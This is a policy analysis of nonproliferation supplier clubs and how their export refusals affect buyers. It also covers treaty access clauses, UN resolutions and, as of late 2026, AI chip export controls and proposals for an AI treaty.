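GAO examined the NSG, the Australia Group and two other clubs, which cover missiles and conventional arms. It counted 951 denial notices, 66% of them from three governments. Depending on the club, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a denial. Some may have had few applications to deny, but the United States had failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 denials since 1996, including 15 for chemicals that could serve as precursors. The destinations included China, India and Syria.

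GAO was mainly worried that a weapons programme could turn to another supplier, but the missing reports make it just as hard to measure how much trade honest buyers lose. It also found that the NSG and the Australia Group did not collect records of the exports their members approved, so neither could calculate a refusal rate even if members reported every denial.

One refusal can also affect sales from several countries. If Germany denies a Kenyan company a chemical reactor vessel, other Australia Group members should consult Germany before approving a similar sale. If the buyer gives up after the first refusal, the statistics will include only one denial, even though several suppliers were effectively out of reach. But a buyer who tries five countries may generate five denials for a single purchase, or may find a supplier outside the clubs and lose only time.

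Delay is easier to measure. Britain's newer licensing system, which handled most applications in 2025, closed 53% of them within 20 working days and 91% within 60. The other 9% took more than twelve weeks. Exporters may have waited longer than these figures show, because the official count restarts when an exporter amends the application and leaves out days when officials are waiting for information. In the first quarter of 2026, the share closed within 20 working days rose to 66%. A three-month delay may be a nuisance for a research laboratory, but a gold mine that runs out of cyanide may have to stop work.

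Banks and shipping companies can prevent a sale that the government would allow. A bank clerk who sees a chemical's name and an unfamiliar buyer may find it easier to reject the payment than to work out whether the sale is legal. Licensing offices don't record such cases, and there are no good figures on how common they are. It would be hard to tell whether the bank rejected a payment because of a club's control list or because of sanctions.

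### How a 1% refusal rate can hide a large loss

Suppose exporters submit 10,000 applications in a year and governments refuse 100 of them, or 1%. Four countries that suppliers distrust account for 200 of the applications but 60 of the refusals. Suppose also that for every application to sell to these countries, another firm has a willing buyer there but doesn't think it worth applying.

| | Four distrusted countries | All other countries | Total |
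|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applications | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Refusals | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Refusal rate | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Possible sales for which no firm applied | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Possible sales lost | 260 of 400 | 40 of 9,800 | 300 of 10,200 |
| Share of possible sales lost | 65% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

The four countries lose 65% of their possible purchases even though the overall refusal rate is 1%. If firms stopped applying to sell to them, the overall rate would fall to 0.4%, but the four countries would lose all their purchases. A falling refusal rate can therefore mean either that governments have become more lenient or that exporters have stopped applying.

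These numbers are invented, but British refusals are concentrated in a similar way. Britain refused 600 standard licences in 2024, and according to Cooley most of the refusals were for exports to China, so at least 300 were. In 2025 Britain issued 622 permanent licences for China. If it issued about as many in 2024, it refused roughly one in three applications to export to China, against one in twenty overall. This estimate is rough because it combines two years and leaves out temporary licences. Including them would lower the rate for China.

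Some buyers work for weapons programmes, so not every lost sale is a loss of peaceful trade. Refusal figures don't show how many such buyers there are. In 2025, British officials reviewed 91 refusals that exporters had appealed against, and upheld 87 of those refusals. The original decisions may have been sound, but the same government made both decisions, and the case for the foreign buyer depends on what the exporter knows.

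### Losses with other causes

Britain's high refusal rate for sales to China is weak evidence against the clubs. The Export Control Joint Unit attributes the rise in refusals since 2022 mainly to Britain's decision to add China to its controls on military end use. Those controls can block ordinary goods that appear on no club's list, and Britain could keep refusing the same sales if it left the Australia Group and the NSG.

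Sanctions can affect a buyer in the same way as the clubs' export controls. A hospital that can't obtain a medicine may not know whether its supplier lacked a licence, feared an American penalty or couldn't find a bank to take the money. Adding up such complaints would therefore overstate how much trade the clubs prevent.

Some buyers also can't afford the goods. A poor country may go without a reactor because it can't borrow the money, train the operators or connect a large power station to a small grid. Removing every control would make little difference to such a country.

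Strict controls can also coexist with large volumes of trade, as they do in China's case. EU governments authorised €9.6 billion of exports to China under individual licences in 2024, more than to any other destination. But a factory could still have been unable to get a particular machine it needed, so the large total doesn't refute a complaint about that machine.

### Who receives civilian nuclear help

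If members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) got the access that Article IV promises, they should receive more civilian nuclear help than comparable countries outside the treaty. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Matthew Fuhrmann tested explanations of this kind on more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers mostly helped their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if the supplier was a democracy, other democracies. Concern about proliferation explained very little.

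More awkwardly for the treaty's supporters, the Belfer Center's *Grand Strategy and the Nuclear Marketplace*, a summary of a seminar on similar data, reports that countries that had legally renounced nuclear weapons were less likely to receive nuclear technology, while countries pursuing the weapons were more likely to.

This supports the complaint that treaty members got a poor deal, but it doesn't show that the clubs were responsible. A country with little interest in nuclear technology gives up little by renouncing the bomb and has little reason to seek a cooperation agreement, so unless the statistics fully account for interest, the treaty could look worse than it was. The data also begin 18 years before the NPT opened for signature and include only eight years after the NSG began to require full-scope safeguards in 1992. Finally, two governments can sign a cooperation agreement without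 ever delivering anything under it.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny*, argues that after India's 1974 nuclear test most major suppliers did reward treaty membership, by making nuclear help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. Her case studies of governments' decisions suggest that the offer persuaded some countries to join. Her finding is compatible with Fuhrmann's if suppliers came to require membership and then favoured their friends among the members. In that case, a member without powerful friends could still receive very little.

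The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also gives help directly through its technical cooperation programme, which pays for training, expert advice and equipment, often for medicine or farming. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, describe the programme as the most widely available source of nuclear assistance.

The International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries small sums in technical aid. Anna Getmansky (2017), in *Who gets what from international organizations?*, calculated that a country received an average of about $403,000 a year between 2004 and 2012, in 2009 dollars. About a fifth of the agency's members received nothing. Most of these were rich countries, which pay into the aid fund and often don't apply for help from it.

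Politics also affected who received this money. Countries were more likely to get help if they sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors or had accepted tougher inspections. Among countries whose policy preferences differed from those of the United States, these factors also increased the amount. Poorer countries were more likely to get help with health and agriculture, whereas help with the nuclear fuel cycle went to relatively well-off ones. But Getmansky could not distinguish countries that the agency had turned down from those that hadn't asked, because the IAEA publishes only the assistance it gives. In one known case, the agency refused Iran's 2006 request for safety-related help with a research reactor.

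Countries on poor terms with the United States could still receive help from the programme. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), reproduced by Iran Watch, reports that the programme gave a total of more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007 to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism at the time of the report. That is about $1.25 million per country per year, roughly three times Getmansky's average, though the periods differ and the two counts may not cover the same spending. India, Israel and Pakistan also received help, although they did not belong to the NPT.

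The IAEA has never had enough money to meet its members' requests, according to PNNL, an American government laboratory, and members have used the gap to press their claims under the NPT. This is a fair complaint against the donors, but closing every supplier club would not resolve it, because the shortage comes from the agency's funding, not from export licences.

### Records that would settle the dispute

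Governments already hold much of the missing evidence. For each item on a club's list, they could publish the number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals by destination, how long each decision took, and the reason for any refusal. They would also have to log informal advice not to apply. In 2002 the United States proposed that NSG members report their approvals to each other, but some worried about revealing commercial secrets. Publishing annual totals for broad groups of goods would reduce that risk, but even a total could identify the deal if a country makes only one purchase a year.

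Customs records would show whether a licence led to a shipment. The British government is working on a system to match licences with customs records. The IAEA could include the requests it turns down in its published figures on technical cooperation.

Buyers' records matter just as much, because the exporter's government never hears about many failed purchases. Researchers could ask a random sample of importers in Kenya or Indonesia which orders fell through, what reason the supplier gave, and whether they found a substitute and at what price. Including unlisted goods in the survey would help separate the effect of club controls from the effects of sanctions, banking problems and lack of money.

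India's entry into the Australia Group in 2018 offers another test. If other members then relaxed their licensing for India, its imports of listed precursors should have grown faster than its imports of similar unlisted chemicals, and faster than comparable non-members' imports of listed precursors. If they didn't grow faster, the licences probably weren't holding back much trade with India, though they might still be holding back trade with countries that suppliers trust less.

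## Attempts to reconcile the clubs with the treaties' other members

Governments outside the supplier clubs also object to rules they had no part in writing, so better trade figures would not settle every complaint. Exporters have mostly responded by explaining the rules and admitting more states to the clubs. Their critics have preferred to work through the treaty bodies and the UN General Assembly, where they can take part in decisions.

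### Explaining the rules

All three clubs publish their lists, so an Indonesian company can look up whether a pump is likely to need a licence, but it cannot find out from them how often suppliers refuse such pumps to Indonesian buyers.

In 2001 the Zangger Committee launched an outreach programme for countries that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but not to the committee. Its talks cover the committee's role, trigger list and conditions of supply, how to join, and the treaty's review conferences. In November 2008 members agreed to expand the programme, and the chair wrote to invite a number of governments to take part.

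The committee says that outreach "will not be a political dialogue". Through the programme, a government that thinks the list is too long can learn why an entry is there but has no say in whether it stays. In 1995 delegates to the NPT conference had asked for wider participation in consultations on how suppliers write their guidelines, which goes further than a briefing on the finished text. The committee's position is reasonable for a question such as whether a valve is specially designed for centrifuges, which engineers can answer better than diplomats, but less reasonable for the conditions of supply, which are political choices.

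Before the 2015 review conference, the committee invited all NPT parties to co-sponsor a working paper that its members had issued on their export procedures. Wide acceptance would have been much better evidence that the parties agree with the committee's list than their silence since 1974. But the committee's own history of the invitation names no government that accepted, and all 39 sponsors of its 2026 paper are members. Some governments may have disagreed with the paper, while others probably had nothing to export and saw no reason to sign a text they hadn't helped to write.

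### South Africa, Argentina, China and India

Several states that joined the nuclear clubs after the Cold War had once been among the hardest to bring into the NPT. South Africa attended the Zangger Committee's meeting in February 1973, then secretly built nuclear weapons. It dismantled them, then joined the NPT in 1991 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1995. Argentina had long rejected the treaty as discriminatory and had secretly built an enrichment plant. It joined the NSG in 1994 and the NPT in 1995, by which time it was selling research reactors abroad. China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the NSG in 2004.

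Not all the states that joined the clubs became defenders of export controls. South Africa hosted the NSG's plenary in 2025, but by then it had voted for all three resolutions against "undue" export restrictions that China had put to the General Assembly. China's record casts more doubt on the idea that joining a club changes a supplier's behaviour. After joining the NSG in 2004, it agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, which does not have full-scope safeguards. China argued that an agreement older than its NSG membership covered the first of these reactors, but other participants disputed this. Since 2016 China has also blocked India's application to join the NSG, insisting that new participants should belong to the NPT.

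In 2002 India's ambassador told the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) that control regimes outside the treaty violated it, but in January 2018 India joined one of those regimes, the Australia Group. Article XI of the CWC had not changed in between, and the group still required licences for sales to the convention's members.

India's position had changed, though. It had a large chemical and pharmaceutical industry with exports to protect, and it wanted to join the NSG, so membership of the Australia Group helped it present itself as a responsible supplier. This suggests that India objected in 2002 at least partly because it had been left out. But the legal objection based on Article XI, which other governments also made, isn't wrong just because India later found it inconvenient.

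Admitting India also did not help Kenya, whose gold mines still need a German licence for sodium cyanide. Kenya could not easily join as India did, because the clubs are for suppliers. To join the Zangger Committee, for instance, an NPT party must be an actual or potential exporter of listed goods, and the existing members must agree by consensus. Countries that import everything they need have the weakest case for membership, although they have the most interest in easier access. South Africa is still the only African country among the committee's 39 members, and Argentina the only Latin American one.

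Wider membership has therefore mostly shifted the divide between members and non-members. In the 1970s the divide was between a largely Western group of exporters and nearly everyone else, and now it is roughly between countries that sell the goods and countries that only buy them. This is an improvement, because a government can build an export industry more easily than it can change its Cold War alliances, but it answers the charge of discrimination only for the states that are admitted.

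The clubs couldn't easily admit every treaty party. Each new member can block decisions, and members of the Australia Group share intelligence about suspicious buyers. They would be unlikely to discuss an Iranian front company in front of an Iranian official. Governments can instead adopt the group's rules without joining, as Albania and Montenegro did in 2025. This avoids these problems for the members, but gives the adopting governments no vote on the lists.

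### The OPCW's framework for Article XI

Buyers have tried to move the argument to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), partly because they already have a vote there. In November 2007 the Non-Aligned Movement and China proposed a plan of action for Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 1 December 2011 the convention's members adopted decision C-16/DEC.10, on the components of an agreed framework for fully implementing the article. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the decision requires the organisation's staff to report every year on what they have done to implement it and on the state of Article XI generally.

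The framework has given the subject a permanent place on the agenda, an annual workshop, and a diplomat who leads the talks between conferences. In 2025 that diplomat was Jamal Nasir of Pakistan, a country that has criticised the Australia Group since 1992. At the conference that November, members received his report, heard from twelve delegations and the European Union, and noted the director-general's account of progress, but took no new decision under that item.

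The Non-Aligned Movement and China were not satisfied. They called the 2011 decision "still applicable" and asked the staff for a full report on the gaps in carrying it out. They also asked the OPCW's governing bodies to consider approving a list of ideas from the workshops, and urged other members to take into account the plan that the Movement and China had proposed in 2007, which had still not been adopted eighteen years later.

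They were also worried about funding for international cooperation and assistance. Their statement says that the OPCW moved "considerable amounts" from that programme to others between 2018 and 2024, but it gives neither a total nor the OPCW's reasons. The conference noted a report on the 2024 transfers, as the organisation's financial rules require.

In the statement, the Non-Aligned Movement and China asked for projects to be delivered more promptly, to reduce the need for transfers, and for a special fund to carry unspent cooperation money from one period to the next. These requests suggest that at least some of the money was unspent, and that the OPCW had not simply cut a programme it disliked. The fund would be a sensible fix, because if a training course slipped by a year, the money for it would still be available.

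Cooperation projects, such as training chemists in Kenya, don't address the original dispute about licences, because the OPCW can't make a country such as Germany approve a shipment. Members could address it more directly by reporting how they had reviewed their own trade rules under Article XI(2)(e) and answering questions about the result. Exporting countries would then have to defend each control to the countries it affects, which may be why cooperation projects have been easier to agree on.

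### A cooperation fund for biology

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have drafted a more elaborate arrangement. Their 2022 review conference decided to develop a mechanism for cooperation under Article X, the convention's access clause, and asked a working group for recommendations. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (1 October 2025) contains the chair's proposal.

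Under the draft, any party could propose a project, for example to equip a laboratory that diagnoses infectious diseases. A steering group of 20 states would choose among the proposals by consensus, and a country should stay out of discussions of its own proposal. All the parties would then approve or reject the chosen projects as a single package at their annual meeting. A voluntary fund would pay for the projects, though recipients would be encouraged to cover 10% of the cost, or 5% if they are among the least developed countries or small island states. The convention's support unit would grow from four staff to seven to run this mechanism and carry out other new tasks.

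Suppose an Indonesian vaccine maker wants a 100-litre fermenter from Denmark. The fund could help Indonesia pay for it, but the maker would still need a Danish export licence. If Denmark refused, Indonesia could raise the refusal at the annual meeting, where parties would discuss "opportunities and obstacles" to cooperation, but the meeting could not overrule Denmark.

The draft does not settle the older argument about what the BWC allows. Its preamble repeats the parties' earlier statements on both peaceful transfers and export controls, so each side could cite the statements that support its position.

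The fund's size would depend on voluntary contributions, a weakness it would share with the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A review conference would set a target, and a government could choose to base its contribution on its share of the UN budget.

As of early December 2026 the mechanism does not appear to exist. The parties had urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but it is still meeting. Even if the group agrees, only a conference of the parties can set up the mechanism, probably the review conference in 2027. Verification is further off, because the draft recommends only that another working group develop measures and report to the review conference after that, in about 2032 on the usual five-year cycle. Exporters would therefore have to keep judging buyers themselves for some years after a cooperation fund began to pay out.

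### Resolution 1540 and a duty for every state

By early 2004 investigators had exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia had made some of the parts. Malaysia belonged to none of the clubs, so their rules did not cover what the factory exported.

In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which is aimed mainly at keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution requires all states to control exports, so Malaysia and the United States now have the same legal duty, which answers one version of the charge of discrimination.

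Critics objected that fifteen governments had imposed permanent obligations on all the others without negotiating a treaty, and India was among those that warned the Council against acting as a legislature. Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan, then elected members of the Council, all voted in favour, so the resolution was not simply the work of the big exporters, though most of the states it binds had no vote.

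The resolution also increased the clubs' influence. It contains no control list but calls on states to develop national ones where necessary, and it defines the relevant goods partly by reference to multilateral treaties and "arrangements", a word diplomats often use for supplier clubs. A small trade ministry that needs a list quickly has every reason to copy one the exporters have already written, even though it had no vote on the entries it will then enforce.

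Resolution 1540 requires every state to control exports but creates no matching duty to share technology. It invites states that can do so to help others set up their controls, but help with writing an export law does not give a country the reactor or fermenter it wants.

### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

China has tried to promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology through General Assembly resolutions. When it introduced the second one in 2022, it argued that too little attention had gone to "unreasonable restrictions" on developing countries' access to technology, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) says the resolutions are meant to strengthen the UN's role and to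 advance non-proliferation and peaceful uses together. Unlike Resolution 1540, they are not binding.

The figures for 2021 below come from the UN General Assembly's record. Those for 2024 come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), which also lists separate votes on two paragraphs.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
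|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2021, whole resolution | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| December 2024, whole resolution | 105 | 53 | 24 |
| December 2024, paragraph on "undue and increasing restrictions" | 92 | 54 | 21 |
| December 2024, paragraph on further dialogue and possible guiding principles | 96 | 54 | 16 |

China won 27 more votes in 2024 than in 2021 because 19 more states took part and eight fewer abstained. The 2021 vote took place on Christmas Eve, so some of the increase may only reflect better attendance.

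Support was lower for the paragraph that criticises export restrictions than for the whole resolution, but 15 fewer states voted on the paragraph. Some of the missing supporters may have disliked it, and others may have missed the vote for unrelated reasons. India, the United States and the United Kingdom were the three countries that asked for votes on the resolution or its paragraphs. India's request doesn't show how it voted, but it was no longer simply one of the critics.

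The objection in the 2024 text applies only to restrictions "incompatible" with states' obligations. An exporting government that already considers its licences compatible with the treaties could therefore fairly easily accept the text without changing anything.

Exporters have a better objection to another passage, in which the UN General Assembly recognised an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of peaceful technology. The three treaties promise this exchange to their own parties. If Pakistan has the same right to nuclear trade as Malaysia, which joined the NPT and opened all its nuclear material to inspectors, Malaysia gets less in return for joining. Iran had made nearly the opposite complaint in 2004, when it wanted the Australia Group to treat CWC members clearly better than non-members.

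China is also in a weak position to demand that others stop restricting exports to gain an advantage, because it does so itself, though the same is true of the United States. In September 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a workshop in Canberra on China's export controls. Participants discussed how states increasingly use such controls against their rivals, especially in the confrontation between China and the United States, and how this could damage the legitimacy of the supplier clubs (SIPRI 2026).

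On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the General Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time. Wan and Cao report that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said it had again passed with a high number of votes, but they give no figures. Guo linked the resolution to artificial intelligence, which he said was developing rapidly while the technological gap between rich and poor countries kept widening.

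## AI chip controls and proposals for an AI treaty today

As of early December 2026, no binding global treaty limits advanced AI or promises anyone a share of it. A country that wants AI chips therefore has no clause to cite like Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which Kenya can cite when its mines wait for cyanide. Exporting states control the chips without such a treaty, and the best-known treaty proposals would rely on those controls.

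Two existing agreements come closest to the proposed AI treaties. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, commits the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but doesn't limit how powerful an AI system may be. The other is the founding treaty of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and eight more soon joined, most of them from Asia, Africa and Latin America. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China later became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement. The objectives in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) include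 increasing access to AI technologies and services, but this goal places no duty on exporters.

### Who supplies compute

Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A few companies dominate each step of its production.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD; Google and Amazon | United States |
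| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet kind, which TSMC uses to make the most advanced chips.

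The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could form an effective supplier club with only five members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with seven governments and the Australia Group with 15, and both had to worry about outside sellers. A chip club would face less outside competition, but its refusals would hurt honest buyers more. A mine that can't get cyanide from Germany can look for another seller, but a university will struggle to find an equal substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

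China is the main alternative supplier. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them, but SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which limits how many chips it can make and how well they perform. If China exported these chips in large quantities, it could supply countries that the club had refused, as French firms might have done in the 1970s if the NSG had left France out.

Taiwan, whose government licenses TSMC's exports, might be unable to join a supplier club whose members must all belong to an AI treaty. It isn't a UN member, and China opposes its participation in treaties open only to states.

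### American, Dutch and Japanese controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly and so escaped the rule. A year later the department dropped the data-speed threshold and extended licensing to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

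These are national rules, but they also cover many chips made abroad. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the United States can require a licence for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology. The United States can therefore impose some controls alone, whereas nuclear exporters had to coordinate theirs through a supplier club.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department greatly expanded its chip export controls and sorted nearly all countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and about twenty others remained largely cut off. Most other countries, including Kenya, Poland and Switzerland, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The European Commission complained that the rule restricted some EU members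 but not others.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would drop the tiers. It said, among other reasons, that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Here an exporting government was making much the same complaint that governments outside the older clubs have made for decades.

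The United States has since negotiated large chip sales with individual governments, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2026 it also began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's less advanced lithography machines that September. The Dutch government was already withholding licences to export ASML's more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Neither country's rules name China. Each country acted under its own law, but according to press reports, the two governments had agreed on the approach with Washington in January 2023. None of the three published an agreement.

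The Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing club, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some electronics. Taiwan does not belong to it. The club works by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block a chip control aimed at itself or China.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica, a group for securing AI supply chains, in December 2025. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan after the group's June 2026 summit. Taiwan attended as a non-signatory, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

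In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies. "Respective" means each government keeps its own controls, and the text contains no common list or rule on when to refuse a licence. The members also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This resembles an access clause but is weaker than the older treaties' duty to facilitate exchange, and the members decide which partners to trust.

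Ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of them (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) were in the middle tier in January 2025. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not sign.

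The signers proposed five working groups, one of them on technology security. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. It defines sensitive technologies as those whose improper transfer could pose economic, military or intelligence risks. Including economic risks makes this definition much broader than the NSG's test for dual-use goods, which covers only nuclear dangers. A government could use the broader definition to justify withholding technology simply to keep a commercial lead.

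Pax Silica is not yet a supplier club like the NSG or the Australia Group, because its members have not agreed on common export controls. Its working group on technology security could draft such controls, but the signers have not specified what the working group will do.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, which allows exports that comply with the rules. The prohibited items would include methods for designing some advanced AI chips and the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

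AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese government's draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface. The controls would therefore not stop a Kenyan company from sending questions to a model on a Chinese server.

China took comments on the draft until 15 November. Exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not directed at any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

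| Measure | Who decides | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| US chip and equipment rules, since 2022 | United States | National, with effects on foreign manufacturers |
| US country tiers, January to May 2025 | United States | National; allies got better terms but no vote |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment rules, since 2023 | Each government | National law, aligned with Washington |
| Pax Silica declarations, 2025 and 2026 | The signers jointly | Shared aims; no common list or licensing rule |
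| Chinese technology catalogue, draft of 2026 | China | National |

### What proposed treaties offer states without chips

In "Chips for Peace" (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies form a coalition based on three commitments. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the first two. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

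O'Keefe's plan puts the supplier club and the promise of access in one agreement. The same governments would control the chips and have to share the benefits, so an exporter could hardly separate its licensing from that promise. But the plan doesn't set how much each country would receive, and the history of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that members would argue about it for decades.

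In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify whether each country regulated AI to an agreed standard. Other states could then refuse to import products that embody AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. A country without chips would know what it had to do to qualify, and a common institution would judge whether it had done so, instead of each exporter deciding separately. Exporters would have one less reason to refuse a certified country, but they would not be obliged to sell to it.

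The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, released in 2023. Parties would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

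The institute's draft is meant to preserve access to today's safe AI applications, but its main benefit for a country without chips would be protection from superintelligence. As Zanders and French argued about the CWC, a promise of access matters most to governments that don't fear the weapon. A government that thinks superintelligence unlikely would see the treaty mostly as a set of limits, even if it had no plans to train a large model.

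In a 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Claire Dennis and colleagues divide benefit-sharing into three kinds: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, and a portion of the money made from AI. If Kenya's health ministry wanted an AI system to read chest X-rays, for example, the first kind could help it build one, the second could let it use an existing one, and the third could help it pay for one.

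- With its own chips, the ministry could train a model on Kenyan patients and keep their records at home. It could also use the chips for something else or resell them, so an exporter would want checks.
- With time on chips in a foreign data centre, it could still train a model, but the host could see how much computing power it used and cut it off.
- With access to a finished model, it would need hardly any chips, but it would depend on the provider's prices and rules.
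- With money, it could choose among these options, but only if a supplier were willing to sell.

Only the first option gives Kenya much independence, and chip controls restrict that option most directly. If a treaty promised only "access to AI", exporters and buyers could interpret the promise in incompatible ways.

### The UN's texts

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. Both call for help to developing countries, and the Chinese-led one focuses on capacity-building, which covers training, infrastructure and other means of using AI. Neither resolution is binding, so neither obliges a government to license chip exports.

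In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres described their roles to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice. Guterres wants governments to use the panel and the dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks.

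A day earlier, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN chief had asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A framework need not be a treaty, and a year would be very fast for a treaty. The American government has so far leaned towards self-regulation instead. In September President Trump gathered technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports.

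According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at the Barbados summit also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. This proposal is more specific than the access clauses of the three weapons treaties. But the help would be voluntary, and no government would have to provide it in return for other countries accepting limits on AI.

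### Who objects to chip controls

Most of the explicit objections come from China. On 12 November 2026 a reporter asked its foreign ministry about a Chinese university that had reportedly obtained H200 chips despite American controls. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said she did not know of the case but condemned "discriminatory lists" and the "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

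Chinese officials and state media also present the issue as one of development. The US State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would use cryptography to verify shipments of sensitive goods. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports that the spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the project in September, said "exclusive groupings" were "not conducive to technological development and progress" in Latin America, the Caribbean and the rest of the Global South. An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calls the declaration "a shackle on development".

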